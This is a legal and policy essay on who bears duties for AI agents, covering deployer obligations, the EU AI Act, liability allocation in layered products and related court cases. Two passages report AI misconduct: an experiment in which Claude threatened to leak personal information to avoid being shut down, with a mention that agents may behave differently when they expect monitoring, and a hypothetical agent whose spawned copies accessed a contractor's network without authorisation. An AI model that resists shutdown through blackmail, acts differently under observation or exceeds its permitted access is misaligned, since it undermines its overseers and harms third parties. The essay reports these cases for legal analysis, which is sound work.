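# Duties on those who run AI agents: licensing, human sign-off, liability and enforcement

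## Deployer duties and the case for aiming at whoever runs the agent

An AI agent is software in which an AI model uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with limited human involvement. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude had to choose the stock, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. It found suppliers for the speciality drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts on request, and lost money over the month. Anthropic repeated the trial with better models and closer oversight, and results in its own offices improved considerably. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

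With this kind of agent, a few settings determine whether a person sees the order for live fish before the money leaves the account. Whoever sets up the agent decides which tools it can call (a supplier's order form, the price list, a payment card), above what sum it must wait for confirmation, whether it goes on to the next step by itself, and who, if anyone, receives its questions. If they raise the sum from zero to $500, most of the shop's business goes through without anyone reviewing it first. This is unattended operation, which means running an agent so that it acts without a person reviewing its actions before they take effect. Whether an agent is unattended depends on how someone runs it, so one firm can run a product unattended while another has a person review the same product's actions.

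The developer builds the model or the agent product; the term in EU law is "provider". The deployer is the person or organisation that runs the agent under its own authority, called the "operator" or "user" in some laws. Anthropic was both when it ran an agent in its own offices. More often the two are different parties, and a law that restricts unattended operation has to bind one or both.

### The argument against full autonomy

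*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, makes one of the best-known arguments for a restriction. It sorts systems into five levels by how much of the program's course the model controls. At the first level, the program only prints the model's answer. At the second, the model's output picks between two paths that a programmer has written. At the third, it picks which function to run and with what inputs. At the fourth, it determines whether the program continues to another step or stops. At the fifth, the model writes new code and the program executes it. A line or two of code is enough to illustrate each level, which suggests how little separates them in practice.

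Mitchell and colleagues then examined how an agent's benefits and risks change from level to level for each of fourteen values, including accuracy, efficiency, privacy and safety. They found that risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy. On security, they argue that up to the fourth level, developers control what code the agent can use and can, for example, block communication with third parties, but an agent that writes and runs its own code can open breaches that no developer foresaw. On safety, they argue that steps that look harmless individually can combine into something harmful. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and only people cross-checking the warning systems exposed the error. They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and they recommend semi-autonomous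 systems that keep some human control. To those who want fully autonomous machines for the sake of science or economic growth, they reply that people should retain some control over even the most capable systems.

Mitchell and colleagues base this argument on product descriptions, surveys and earlier papers, and did not measure accident rates at different levels of autonomy. Their own review also credits higher autonomy with more assistance and, where the system is accurate, more efficiency, which is in tension with "no clear benefit". They define their top level by code execution, which differs from unattended operation. A programmer may read every script before it runs, while a much simpler agent with a payment card runs unwatched for a month. Agents that produce software are now in wide use, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, so a ban on building anything at the fifth level could cover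 products on which many firms already rely. How many would depend on what counts as running code "beyond predefined constraints", the phrase Mitchell and colleagues use.

The paper's title addresses developers, but its argument centers on users, because the risk rises as they cede control. The paper calls for common labels for the levels, reliable override systems and ways to verify that agents stay within limits, but it doesn't settle who would have to provide them. A legislature has to decide this, because an authority needs somebody to inspect and a victim needs somebody to sue. A rule for developers might forbid them to sell an agent that runs without human approvals. But anyone with access to a model can write the code that runs it as an agent, and a business that wants to avoid approvals has a strong incentive to do so. A rule for deployers would leave the product on the market and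 restrict how people run it.

### Four legal instruments

Licensing requires the deployer to obtain permission before running an agent, and the authority can refuse the permission or withdraw it later. Registration is lighter because the deployer only has to enter its identity or its agent in a record, without needing approval. Sign-off requires a named person to decide before an agent's action or output takes effect. Strict liability makes someone pay for the harm an agent causes, whether or not that person was careless, but does not restrict how the agent operates.

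A legislature could place a licence, a registration duty or strict liability on developers just as well as on deployers, but human sign-off is harder to assign to developers. The developer of a general shop agent has nobody in the shop who knows whether an order for live fish is a mistake or a request from the aquarium club. A legislature that wants human approval of individual actions will therefore largely have to place that duty on deployers.

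### What speaks for binding the deployer

The deployer normally grants an agent whatever access it has. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform and any method, how often it should ask for consent, and how the user would notice that something had gone wrong. A developer can supply default answers to these questions, but the user knows what the money is for and can set the limits.

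Courts may hold deployers responsible for their agents without new legislation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a court is likely to treat an agent as its deployer's instrument and the deployer as bound by what the agent does. Such a finding depends on control, which a deployer probably has if it can configure, constrain and terminate the agent. The same work points out that an agent cannot owe duties, so any duty has to fall on a person or a firm.

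If the law does not name that person or firm, somebody pays anyway. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault, works through a scenario in which the AI system carries 15% of the blame. If the deployer absorbs all of it, the deployer ends with 55%, the user with 35% and the victim with 10%. Any part of the 15% that goes elsewhere either raises the user's bill or cuts the victim's compensation. (The study separates the AI deployer from the user, so its "deployer" stands closer to the firm that supplies the system than the word does in EU law.)

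Knowledge of the setting is another reason to place duties on whoever runs the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that model developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once a model is part of a particular agent, with particular tools and in a particular workplace. Firms further down the chain understand that context better, so they have to do part of the risk management.

The deployer also gains when an agent's actions go unreviewed, because it saves the reviewers' wages. If customers or strangers bear the resulting losses, the deployer will run more agents with less review than it would if it bore those losses itself.

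### What speaks against it

The deployer cannot see inside the model. Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that courts are drawn to the most visible human at the point of injury, such as the physician who followed a diagnostic system or the loan officer who accepted a credit score. That person seems able to have prevented the harm but has no meaningful control over the risks built into the system. Segal would concentrate liability on whoever can observe and govern such risks across all cases, using control over training data, model design and monitoring to identify that party. The argument is persuasive for the individual physician but weaker for the hospital that bought the system, because the hospital sees thousands of cases and can switch the system off.

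Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why a deployer may be unable to find out what harm a model is capable of. Anthropic placed Claude in a simulated company with access to internal email and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The agent learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to disclose unrelated personal information unless they dropped the plan. A cautious deployer might have withheld access to the email, but it could not have learned from the settings that the model was capable of blackmail. A trial run might not have revealed this either, since other research they cite indicates that agents can behave differently when they expect monitoring.

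A deployer rule also lets developers pass the burden down. Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software suppliers have in some settings shifted the management of risk on to end users who had little practical control over it. They add that some protections work better in the model itself. For example, stopping a model once from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable than having every agent builder add an overlapping safeguard. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) goes further and treats the responsibility of the companies behind the agents as the real issue. It warns that the more the law attributes independent agency to software, the more those companies will try to limit their liability for what their "agents" do.

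Lastly, there are many deployers, and a good number of them are poor. Few firms can build the most capable models, but anyone with an account or a downloaded model can run an agent. An authority could keep a team of inspectors on each large developer, but never on each deployer. A damages award also deters little when the defendant is judgment-proof, meaning that they have too few reachable assets to pay it. In an earlier draft of *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt considers a rule that would hold agents built for a specific field to a higher standard of care, and notes that well-resourced developers such as OpenAI and Google might respond by leaving that field to weaker companies with less safe products. A heavy duty on deployers could likewise worsen the problem by moving work from large firms to small contractors with few assets.

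### The cheapest avoider of harm

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, has long had to choose between two parties who could each have prevented an accident. Much of the modern thinking goes back to Guido Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents*, which Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, ranks as the most important work of tort theory in half a century. Lawyers took from it the idea that a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) gives the example of a dangerous product, which the producer can make safer or the user can handle more carefully.

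Which party is the cheapest avoider depends on the kind of failure, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent that pays invoices costs the clients of each firm that runs it $1,000 a year. The firm can prevent this loss by having a clerk confirm every payment to a new payee, at $100 a year. The developer could prevent it by rebuilding the product, at $400 a year for each customer. The firm is the cheapest avoider, and making the developer bear the loss would buy the same safety at four times the price. Now suppose instead that the losses come from a flaw in the model, that 100,000 firms run the agent, and that the developer could fix the flaw everywhere with one $2 million round of retraining. Clerks at all those firms would cost $10 million a year, so the developer is the cheapest avoider. A single agent can fail in both ways in the same week.

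The cheapest-avoider rule also fits poorly when each party's precautions depend on the other's. Let x and y be what two parties spend on care, and l(x, y) the expected accident loss. The aim is to minimize the total, l(x, y) + x + y. The rule fits cases where one party's care makes the other's pointless, so that either x or y is zero at the best outcome. Many precautions against an agent's errors work differently. A reviewer in the shop can stop a bad order only if the developer has built in a pause, and the pause is useless without a reviewer. Each party's spending then makes the other's more valuable, the best outcome has both parties spending something, and a law that binds only one of them will not achieve it.

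Even when only one party should take care, liability may not make that party do so. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that this problem arises when neither party knows the other's costs, because neither can then predict whom a court will hold liable after an accident. Care by either party also lowers the expected liability of both, so each has a reason to wait for the other. Together they take too little care, which Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call a tragedy of common safety. Fines for breaking a rule of conduct avoid this problem because they apply whether or not an accident follows. That is an argument for writing duties down in advance instead of leaving everything to lawsuits. But Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa acknowledge that they assume an ideal regulator, free of capture by private interests. Their typical parties are also strangers, such as two drivers on the same road, whereas a developer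 and a deployer usually have a contract and could agree on who does what. It is unclear, though, how much a small firm negotiates when it accepts a large developer's standard terms.

Because costs are hard to observe, courts look at what they can see. In horse accident cases, according to *Horse Cases, the Cheapest Cost Avoider Rule, and Liability*, they compare what the owner and rider knew and how much each controlled. The paper applies the same test to highly autonomous vehicles and finds that the manufacturer will almost always be the cheapest cost avoider. The analogy holds only partly for agents. As people step back from individual decisions, more of the knowledge and control does lie with the developer. But unlike a passenger in a driverless car, who has not chosen its brakes, an agent's deployer has chosen its budget, its tools and the point at which it must ask a human.

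This is why many proposals bind both parties. Kolt's draft considers liability for those who design, deploy and supervise agents. *Operational Agency* (2026) would treat an agent's goals, predictive abilities and safety features as evidence of the developer's design choices, and would judge the user by what the user knew or could have known about them. A user who overrode a known safeguard would then carry more of the blame, and the developer less. After the law has assigned primary liability, some harm remains, and tort systems have traditionally put that loss entirely on the injurer or entirely on the victim. *Sharing Residual Liability*, an economic study, considers the virtues and limits of splitting it between them. It supports a split between developer and deployer only indirectly, because its model concerns injurer and victim.

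### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 binds both providers and deployers. Its Article 26, which runs to twelve paragraphs on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is probably the fullest set of deployer duties in force or pending anywhere. Deployers must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and ensure that any input data they control is relevant and representative. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the supervising authority, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

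Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Deployers must also tell individuals when a system makes or helps make decisions about them in areas the Act lists. They must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

Compared with the four instruments, Article 26 is mild. It requires no general licence. The nearest equivalent is the authorisation that police must obtain, within 48 hours at the latest, when they use after-the-fact biometric identification to search for a suspect. Only public bodies have to register, and the article sets no rule on compensation. Most important for unattended operation, it requires a competent person to oversee the system but not to approve each action before it takes effect. A firm could let a recruitment agent reject applicants by itself all night, as long as a suitable person monitors it and the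 provider's instructions do not require more. The duties of use, oversight and monitoring all refer back to those instructions, so if the provider asks little in them, its customers will have few duties.

Article 26 applies only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU product laws, or if its intended use falls in an area listed in Annex III of the Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these areas include recruitment and workforce management, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and justice. Running a vending machine is not on the list. The boundary is less clear for general-purpose agents. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system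 counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, and that a disclaimer alone is not enough if those uses remain feasible and foreseeable. If the final guidelines keep this rule, a shop might owe Article 26 duties for a purchasing agent even if it never puts the agent to a high-risk use.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under product law. According to its recitals, the reason was that technical standards and national authorities were late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the delay covers deployers as well as providers. The new dates do not depend on whether the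 standards are ready, as Legal 500 points out, so firms should not count on another extension. For systems that reach the market before the relevant date, the Act will generally apply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Agent products change often, so many may lose this exemption quickly, but a deployer could have an incentive to stay on an old version.

In the meantime, deployers must respect the Act's prohibitions, disclose deepfakes, and tell people when emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is being used on them. Every organisation running an agent has one duty that applies whatever the agent does. It concerns training, and the Omnibus weakened it. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level.

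### Three tests for a deployer rule

The first test is how many of the agents that run unattended have a deployer whom the law binds and an authority can find. Article 26 deliberately leaves out most ordinary commercial agents, unless the draft guidelines bring them in. The second test is whether the rule changes conduct, so that deployers narrow their agents' permissions or somebody with the power to refuse actually reads the order for live fish. A new policy document is not evidence of either. Nobody can check this for the high-risk duties before December 2027. The third test is how much expense and delay the rule causes, and who bears them. There is already a little evidence on this, since the EU's legislators justified the Omnibus partly by a compliance burden "heavier than expected", more than a year before the first deployer has to comply with Article 26.

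## Identifying the responsible deployer in a layered agent product

A rule for deployers works only if an authority or a victim can tell who the deployer is. But many agents are layered products in which several parties supply the model, the software that runs it, the application and the settings, and each can blame another after an accident.

In a hypothetical case, a ten-person firm manages flats for landlords, pays repair bills out of the landlords' money, and uses an agent to handle the invoices. One company supplies the model, which reads each invoice and chooses the next step. A volunteer-maintained open-source framework turns the model's choices into calls to other software. A vendor sells the application, which connects to the firm's email and bank and, by default, holds any payment above $500 until somebody confirms it. The consultant who set up the application raised that threshold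 to $20,000 because the staff complained about the confirmations. An employee then tells the agent to pay everything overdue. One invoice has a roofer's name but a fraudster's account number, and the agent pays it without confirmation, sending the fraudster $18,000 of a landlord's money.

Every party contributed to the loss. The model accepted the new account number, the framework had no check of its own, the vendor let customers raise the threshold without limit, the consultant raised it, and the employee's instruction covered invoices that nobody had read. The party that should repay the landlord's $18,000 may not be the one that should have had a person review the payment, which is the one a supervising authority would want to identify.

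### Four tests for the deployer

A legislature could define the deployer by control of the agent's permissions, by benefit, by branding or by contract.

| Party | Control of permissions | Benefit | Branding | Role in the contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Can cut off access to the model | Usage fees | Little or none | Supplier |
| Framework volunteers | None | None | None | Licensor, without warranty |
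| Vendor | Sets the range of settings, can suspend the account | Subscription | Name on the application | Supplier |
| Consultant | Full during set-up, later only with a login | Fee | None | Depends on the agreement |
| Employee | Within the limits the firm allows | Less routine work | None | None |
| Firm | Can change the threshold or stop the agent | A bookkeeper's wages | Name on emails to landlords and roofers | Customer |

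Control best fits the rule's purpose, because whoever can lower the threshold can end unattended operation. But several parties may have control at once. If the consultant keeps an administrator's login and runs the same agent for forty firms at a monthly fee, they may know the threshold when the firm does not.

Benefit is a poor test of which party is responsible, because everyone except the volunteers gains something. Under a narrower test, the responsible party would be whoever saves the reviewer's wages, which is the firm, but a vendor that charges per payment also gains when nobody slows the payments down. Branding is more useful to outsiders such as the landlord, who cannot see the settings, has dealt only with the firm and may never have heard of the vendor. Yet a firm can put its name on a product without being able to alter anything in it. The contract is the easiest evidence to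 produce in court, but the stronger party usually writes it.

EU law comes closest to the control test, since it defines the deployer as whoever uses the system under their own authority. The employee acts on the firm's authority, so the firm is the deployer, and a consultant who configures the agent and leaves is not. The consultant with forty clients is a harder case, because both the consultant and each client could plausibly be using the agent under their own authority, and the definition does not limit the role to one party.

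### How Article 25 turns a customer into a provider

Gardhouse and colleagues describe three roles in the Act's value chain. In the example, the model company is the provider of a general-purpose model, the vendor is the provider of an AI system, and the firm is the deployer. The volunteers and the consultant have no obvious place. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that real chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's roles suggest. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes a finer division into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, but this doesn't clearly cover the consultant either, since changing one payment threshold hardly makes someone an integrator.

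Roles can also change after the sale. Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party may take on a provider's duties in three situations, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
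- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the system becomes high-risk as a result.

The property firm should worry most about a change of purpose. Suppose a manager has the agent sort job applications as well. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list, so if the vendor sold the product for accounts only, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then manage the system's risks continuously, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, keep technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements. Paying invoices is not on the list, so the firm can raise the payment threshold to any sum without becoming a provider. For such a product, whether Article 25 makes the firm a provider depends on what the agent is for, not on whether anyone reviews its actions.

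The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, also amended Article 25. Once a customer becomes the provider, the vendor ceases to be the provider of that system but must cooperate with the customer. Under the amended text, this cooperation includes providing technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, for example for testing. A separate paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, now expressly including suppliers of models, to agree in writing on the information and access that the provider needs. People who publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

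The vendor can avoid the duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The draft guidelines' rule on general-purpose systems gives it another reason to specify this clearly, because a vendor that advertises its agent for any office task and rules out recruitment only in its terms of service would still be the provider of a high-risk system.

A vendor that consistently excludes recruitment, however, avoids both the high-risk classification and the duty to cooperate with a customer who ignores the exclusion. That customer then has a provider's duties but no claim under this rule to the vendor's help. This is defensible, because a vendor should not have to support a use it forbade, but it leaves applicants with a system whose legal provider knows very little about it. DLA Piper (2026) likewise points out that the user of a multi-purpose tool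 such as Microsoft Copilot determines the specific use and may therefore take on provider obligations.

The guidelines are a draft and may change. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that will explain in more detail when each of the three situations arises.

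### Divided knowledge and control

Gardhouse and colleagues call the underlying difficulty a "many-hands problem", in which responsibility, control and knowledge lie with different parties and none has a complete view of the risk. The Act assumes that downstream parties can manage risks using what upstream parties disclose. But the property firm could receive a full list of the model's known failures and still be unable to stop an $18,000 payment if the application had no way to pause it. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore argue that downstream parties also need technical means to monitor and override an agent.

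Gardhouse and colleagues consider the tools that agents call perhaps the hardest part of the problem. The supplier of a service that looks up account numbers, for instance, may be neither a model provider nor a system provider. The Act relies mainly on contracts between such suppliers and the providers of high-risk systems. The EU's AI Office may draft voluntary model terms for these contracts, but Gardhouse and colleagues find it unclear whether the terms will produce the necessary cooperation. They suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information the Act already requires. That could help an authority notice that the same tool had failed at many firms, but it would not recover the landlord's money. The Act gives individuals no right to sue, so the landlord would have to bring a claim under other law.

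### Moffatt, Mobley and Perplexity

Tribunals have already decided who is responsible for automated systems, mostly under laws that predate AI agents. They have looked at different facts each time.

Moffatt v. Air Canada, decided in February 2024, concerned a chatbot on the airline's website that wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada denied liability for the chatbot's answer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. (California's AB 316 now bars a related defence, that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.) The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whoever had built the chatbot, and awarded about C$800. On this approach the landlord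 would not need to look beyond the property firm, but the decision does not bind other courts.

Mobley v. Workday concerns the liability of a software supplier. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and alleged that it discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf, because the employers had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting applicants to it. In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether any discrimination took place. By analogy, a vendor whose application chooses which invoices to pay is closer to a delegate than one whose application only displays them. The analogy is limited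 because the discrimination statutes expressly extend an employer's liability to its agents, and no such statute covers the landlord's loss.

In Amazon v. Perplexity, the court placed responsibility on the user. The case concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, which has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, the browser runs on the user's computer. The assistant sends screenshots of what the browser displays to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, and California's equivalent. It argued that the assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed them. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser's address autofill and argued that its own computers never accessed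 Amazon's.

In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site. She extended to AI agents a precedent that lets a platform revoke a third party's access even when users have voluntarily shared their login details. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) traces that precedent to a 2016 dispute between Facebook and Power Ventures. Stockopedia reports that at the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung said one could see the user as handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers.

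On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on appeal in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* because the user, with the tool's help, was the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the panel reasoned that the statute applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person and not a tool, and that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The panel also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It expressly limited its ruling to the record before it.

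The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, and the dispute continues. The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eslinger reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) that a district judge had narrowed Amazon's amended lawsuit but let its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead.

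For layered products, the most important feature of the August ruling is that it relies on where the software runs. If the invoice agent logged in to the bank from the vendor's servers, the ruling would not settle who had "accessed" the bank. A vendor that wants its customers to be the responsible party therefore has a reason to move the login to its customers' computers, even if it still controls every choice the agent makes.

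### What supplier terms can and cannot shift

Suppose the vendor's terms make the customer responsible for every payment, include no promise to detect fraud, and cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees, which are $2,400 for this firm. The consultant has agreed to cover configuration errors, but trades through a company with $5,000 in the bank. If the landlord recovers the $18,000 from the firm, the firm can recover at most $7,400 from the vendor and consultant, and bears at least $10,600. Courts often enforce terms like the vendor's between businesses, although some legal systems strike out unfair ones.

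The contracts do not bind the landlord, who signed none of them. He can sue the vendor or the consultant directly if the law gives him a claim, and the $2,400 cap would not normally apply to him. But many common-law courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the firm may be the only party he can successfully sue, though the contracts would not be the reason.

A private contract also usually cannot remove a public duty, though a statute may allow it. Under the draft guidelines, when a firm puts its own name on a high-risk system, the parties may agree to allocate the obligations differently. The guidelines include no such exception for a substantial modification or a change of purpose. If the property firm has its accounts agent sort job applications, the firm becomes a provider regardless of what it agreed with the vendor.

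A legislature could go further and make the validity of these terms depend on what the vendor supplies. A clause that makes the customer responsible for payments would take effect only if the customer also received a threshold it could lower, a way to stop the agent and notice of changes to the model. Vendors might respond with controls that few customers could find or understand. An authority could check for this by asking a sample of customers to stop their agents.

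### Copies, sub-agents and outside agents

An agent may also start other agents, which makes the chain harder to follow. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*, cite Kimi K2.5, a current model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents. They imagine a user in 2030 who accepts an agent's offer to speed up the home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and sends out small, cheap agents to probe the router and nearby access points. Three months later, the FBI tells the user that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. The small agents no longer exist, and the agent that approved the connection has a version number nobody recognises.

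Arbel and colleagues argue that the law must first establish which AI took an action, and that even the number of candidates is unclear, because the original agent and its copies might count as one agent or eighteen. They distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identification ties each action to a human principal, much as banks must tie transactions to identifiable customers. Thick identification separates the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that penalties can influence the right one. They believe the law will need both, because people will not be able to control every agent perfectly, and they propose a new kind of legal entity for this purpose.

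A rule that holds deployers responsible only requires identifying the deployer, not the particular copy of the agent that acted. If the invoice agent starts five copies and one of them pays the fraudster, it makes no difference to the landlord which copy it was. The law can treat everything an agent starts as part of the original deployer's operation. This is harder to justify when the agent consults an outside agent, such as a verification service that wrongly confirms the roofer's new account number. Someone else runs that service, perhaps for thousands of customers, so there are two deployers, one responsible for the payment and one for the check. Without a reliable record of what each agent did, each deployer can blame the other's agent.

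How agents are counted still matters if the law charges a fee for each agent or limits how many one person may supervise, because a deployer could present eighteen running copies as a single agent. A limit on the number or value of unreviewed payments would be harder to avoid this way, because the bank's records show the payments regardless of how many agents made them.

### Three ways to draft the rule

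A legislature could require a single named deployer for every agent. Inspectors would know whom to visit, and the named party would know that it could not leave the checking to others. But the parties would choose the name. A vendor could insert the customer's name in its standard terms, and a large company could name a contractor with no assets. Signs of this would be one tiny company acting as deployer for thousands of agents, or deployers who do not know their agent's payment threshold. The law could reduce the problem by accepting only a party that can change the agent's permissions and stop it.

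Joint liability would let the landlord collect the full $18,000 from any party legally responsible for the loss, and that party could then seek contributions from the others. This helps with the many-hands problem because the victim doesn't have to work out what each layer did. But a vendor could sell through a subsidiary with few assets, or demand that its customers reimburse it. Either would return the cost to the small firm. If the legislature exempted open-source volunteers, as the Omnibus does for written agreements, a company might publish a risky component as open source to gain the same protection. Joint responsibility also works badly for duties of conduct. If the firm, the vendor and the consultant all had to ensure that a person checked large payments, each would have a reason to wait for the others, as Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa showed for accident liability.

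A default deployer rule would presume that the party whose accounts or credentials the agent uses is the deployer, unless another party accepts the role in writing. In the example this is the firm, because the agent pays from the firm's bank account. Somebody would then hold the role even if no contract mentioned it. The consultant with forty clients could accept it for a fee, and might do the job better than each client would. A party could evade the rule by paying a shell company to accept the role, so an acceptance should count only if the accepting party controls the settings and can pay for foreseeable losses. If either condition fails, the role should return to the default party. The rule could also fail because no supplier accepts the role, which would leave small customers with a duty that many of them cannot perform. An authority could detect this by counting acceptances.

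For duties of conduct, such as having a person confirm large payments, the default deployer seems the most workable choice, because one party has to know that the job is its own. For compensation, joint liability would serve the landlord better, because the party best placed to check a payment may be unable to repay it, provided the liability covered only parties that could have changed the permissions or built in a pause. The firm would then have to arrange the check, and the landlord could claim against the firm, the vendor or the consultant. The vendor would pay for some carelessness by customers it cannot supervise, and would probably raise its prices or stop them from setting the threshold at $20,000.

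## Exempting personal use and small businesses

If the law presumes that an agent's deployer is whoever owns the accounts it uses, a retired teacher whose agent files her newsletters is a deployer. Legislatures usually exempt people like her. The state has little reason to supervise households and could not inspect millions of them, and most mistakes will hurt only the person who made them. Small businesses often get relief as well, because the fixed costs of compliance take a larger share of their income. Both exemptions assume that the exempt party can do little harm to strangers. This assumption is weaker for agents, because one person at home can have an agent send thousands of messages overnight.

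### Personal, non-professional use

The AI Act's deployer duties do not apply to individuals who use an AI system for a purely personal, non-professional activity. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, such users do not count as deployers. Because the exclusion depends on the activity rather than the person, an accountant who uses the same agent to plan a family holiday and reconcile a client's books is exempt only when planning the holiday.

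EU data protection law has an older exemption with similar wording, for "purely personal or household" activities, and the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted it narrowly. In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish, used her home computer to set up web pages about herself and 18 colleagues. She described their work and hobbies with mild humour, gave some telephone numbers, and mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working part-time. She was fined SEK 4,000 (about €450). The court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003) held that her pages were not a purely personal or domestic activity. Out-Law quotes the court's reason, that publication on the internet made the data accessible to "an indefinite number of people".

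In 2014 the Court held that using a camera that covers a public space, even partially, is not a purely personal or household activity, so František Ryneš lost the exemption. He had fixed a camera under the eaves of his family's home in the Czech Republic after several attacks on it. The camera filmed his own entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. He published nothing, and only he had access to the recordings. When a shot from a catapult broke another window, the footage helped to identify two suspects, one of whom asked the authorities whether the camera was lawful. In the judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-212/13, Ryneš*, the Court relied on the word "purely" and on the principle that exceptions to the protection of private life must go no further than strictly necessary. Letters and address books stay exempt, even if they incidentally concern other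 people's private lives. The Court added that the law could still take account of Ryneš's interest in protecting his family and property.

Lindqvist and Ryneš fell outside the exemption because their activities affected people beyond the household, even though neither was running a business. Courts could easily apply the same reasoning to the AI Act, which also uses the word "purely" and aims to protect fundamental rights. They might hesitate because Article 26 has no general equivalent of the balancing of interests that was available to Ryneš.

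The European Commission interpreted the exclusion for personal use narrowly in its May 2026 draft guidelines on the Act's transparency duties. The blog Ravinote (2026) quotes the draft as saying that a publicly available deep fake "should not be considered a purely personal non-professional activity", and gives the example of a fake video of a mayor. Conventus Law called the draft's exclusion "narrower than it reads". The Commission published the final version, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), in July. William Fry points out that it is not binding.

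### Three private users

The retired teacher is probably exempt on this reading. Her agent sorts private correspondence, which the Court expressly kept within the data protection exemption. It makes no difference that her friends' letters mention their divorces.

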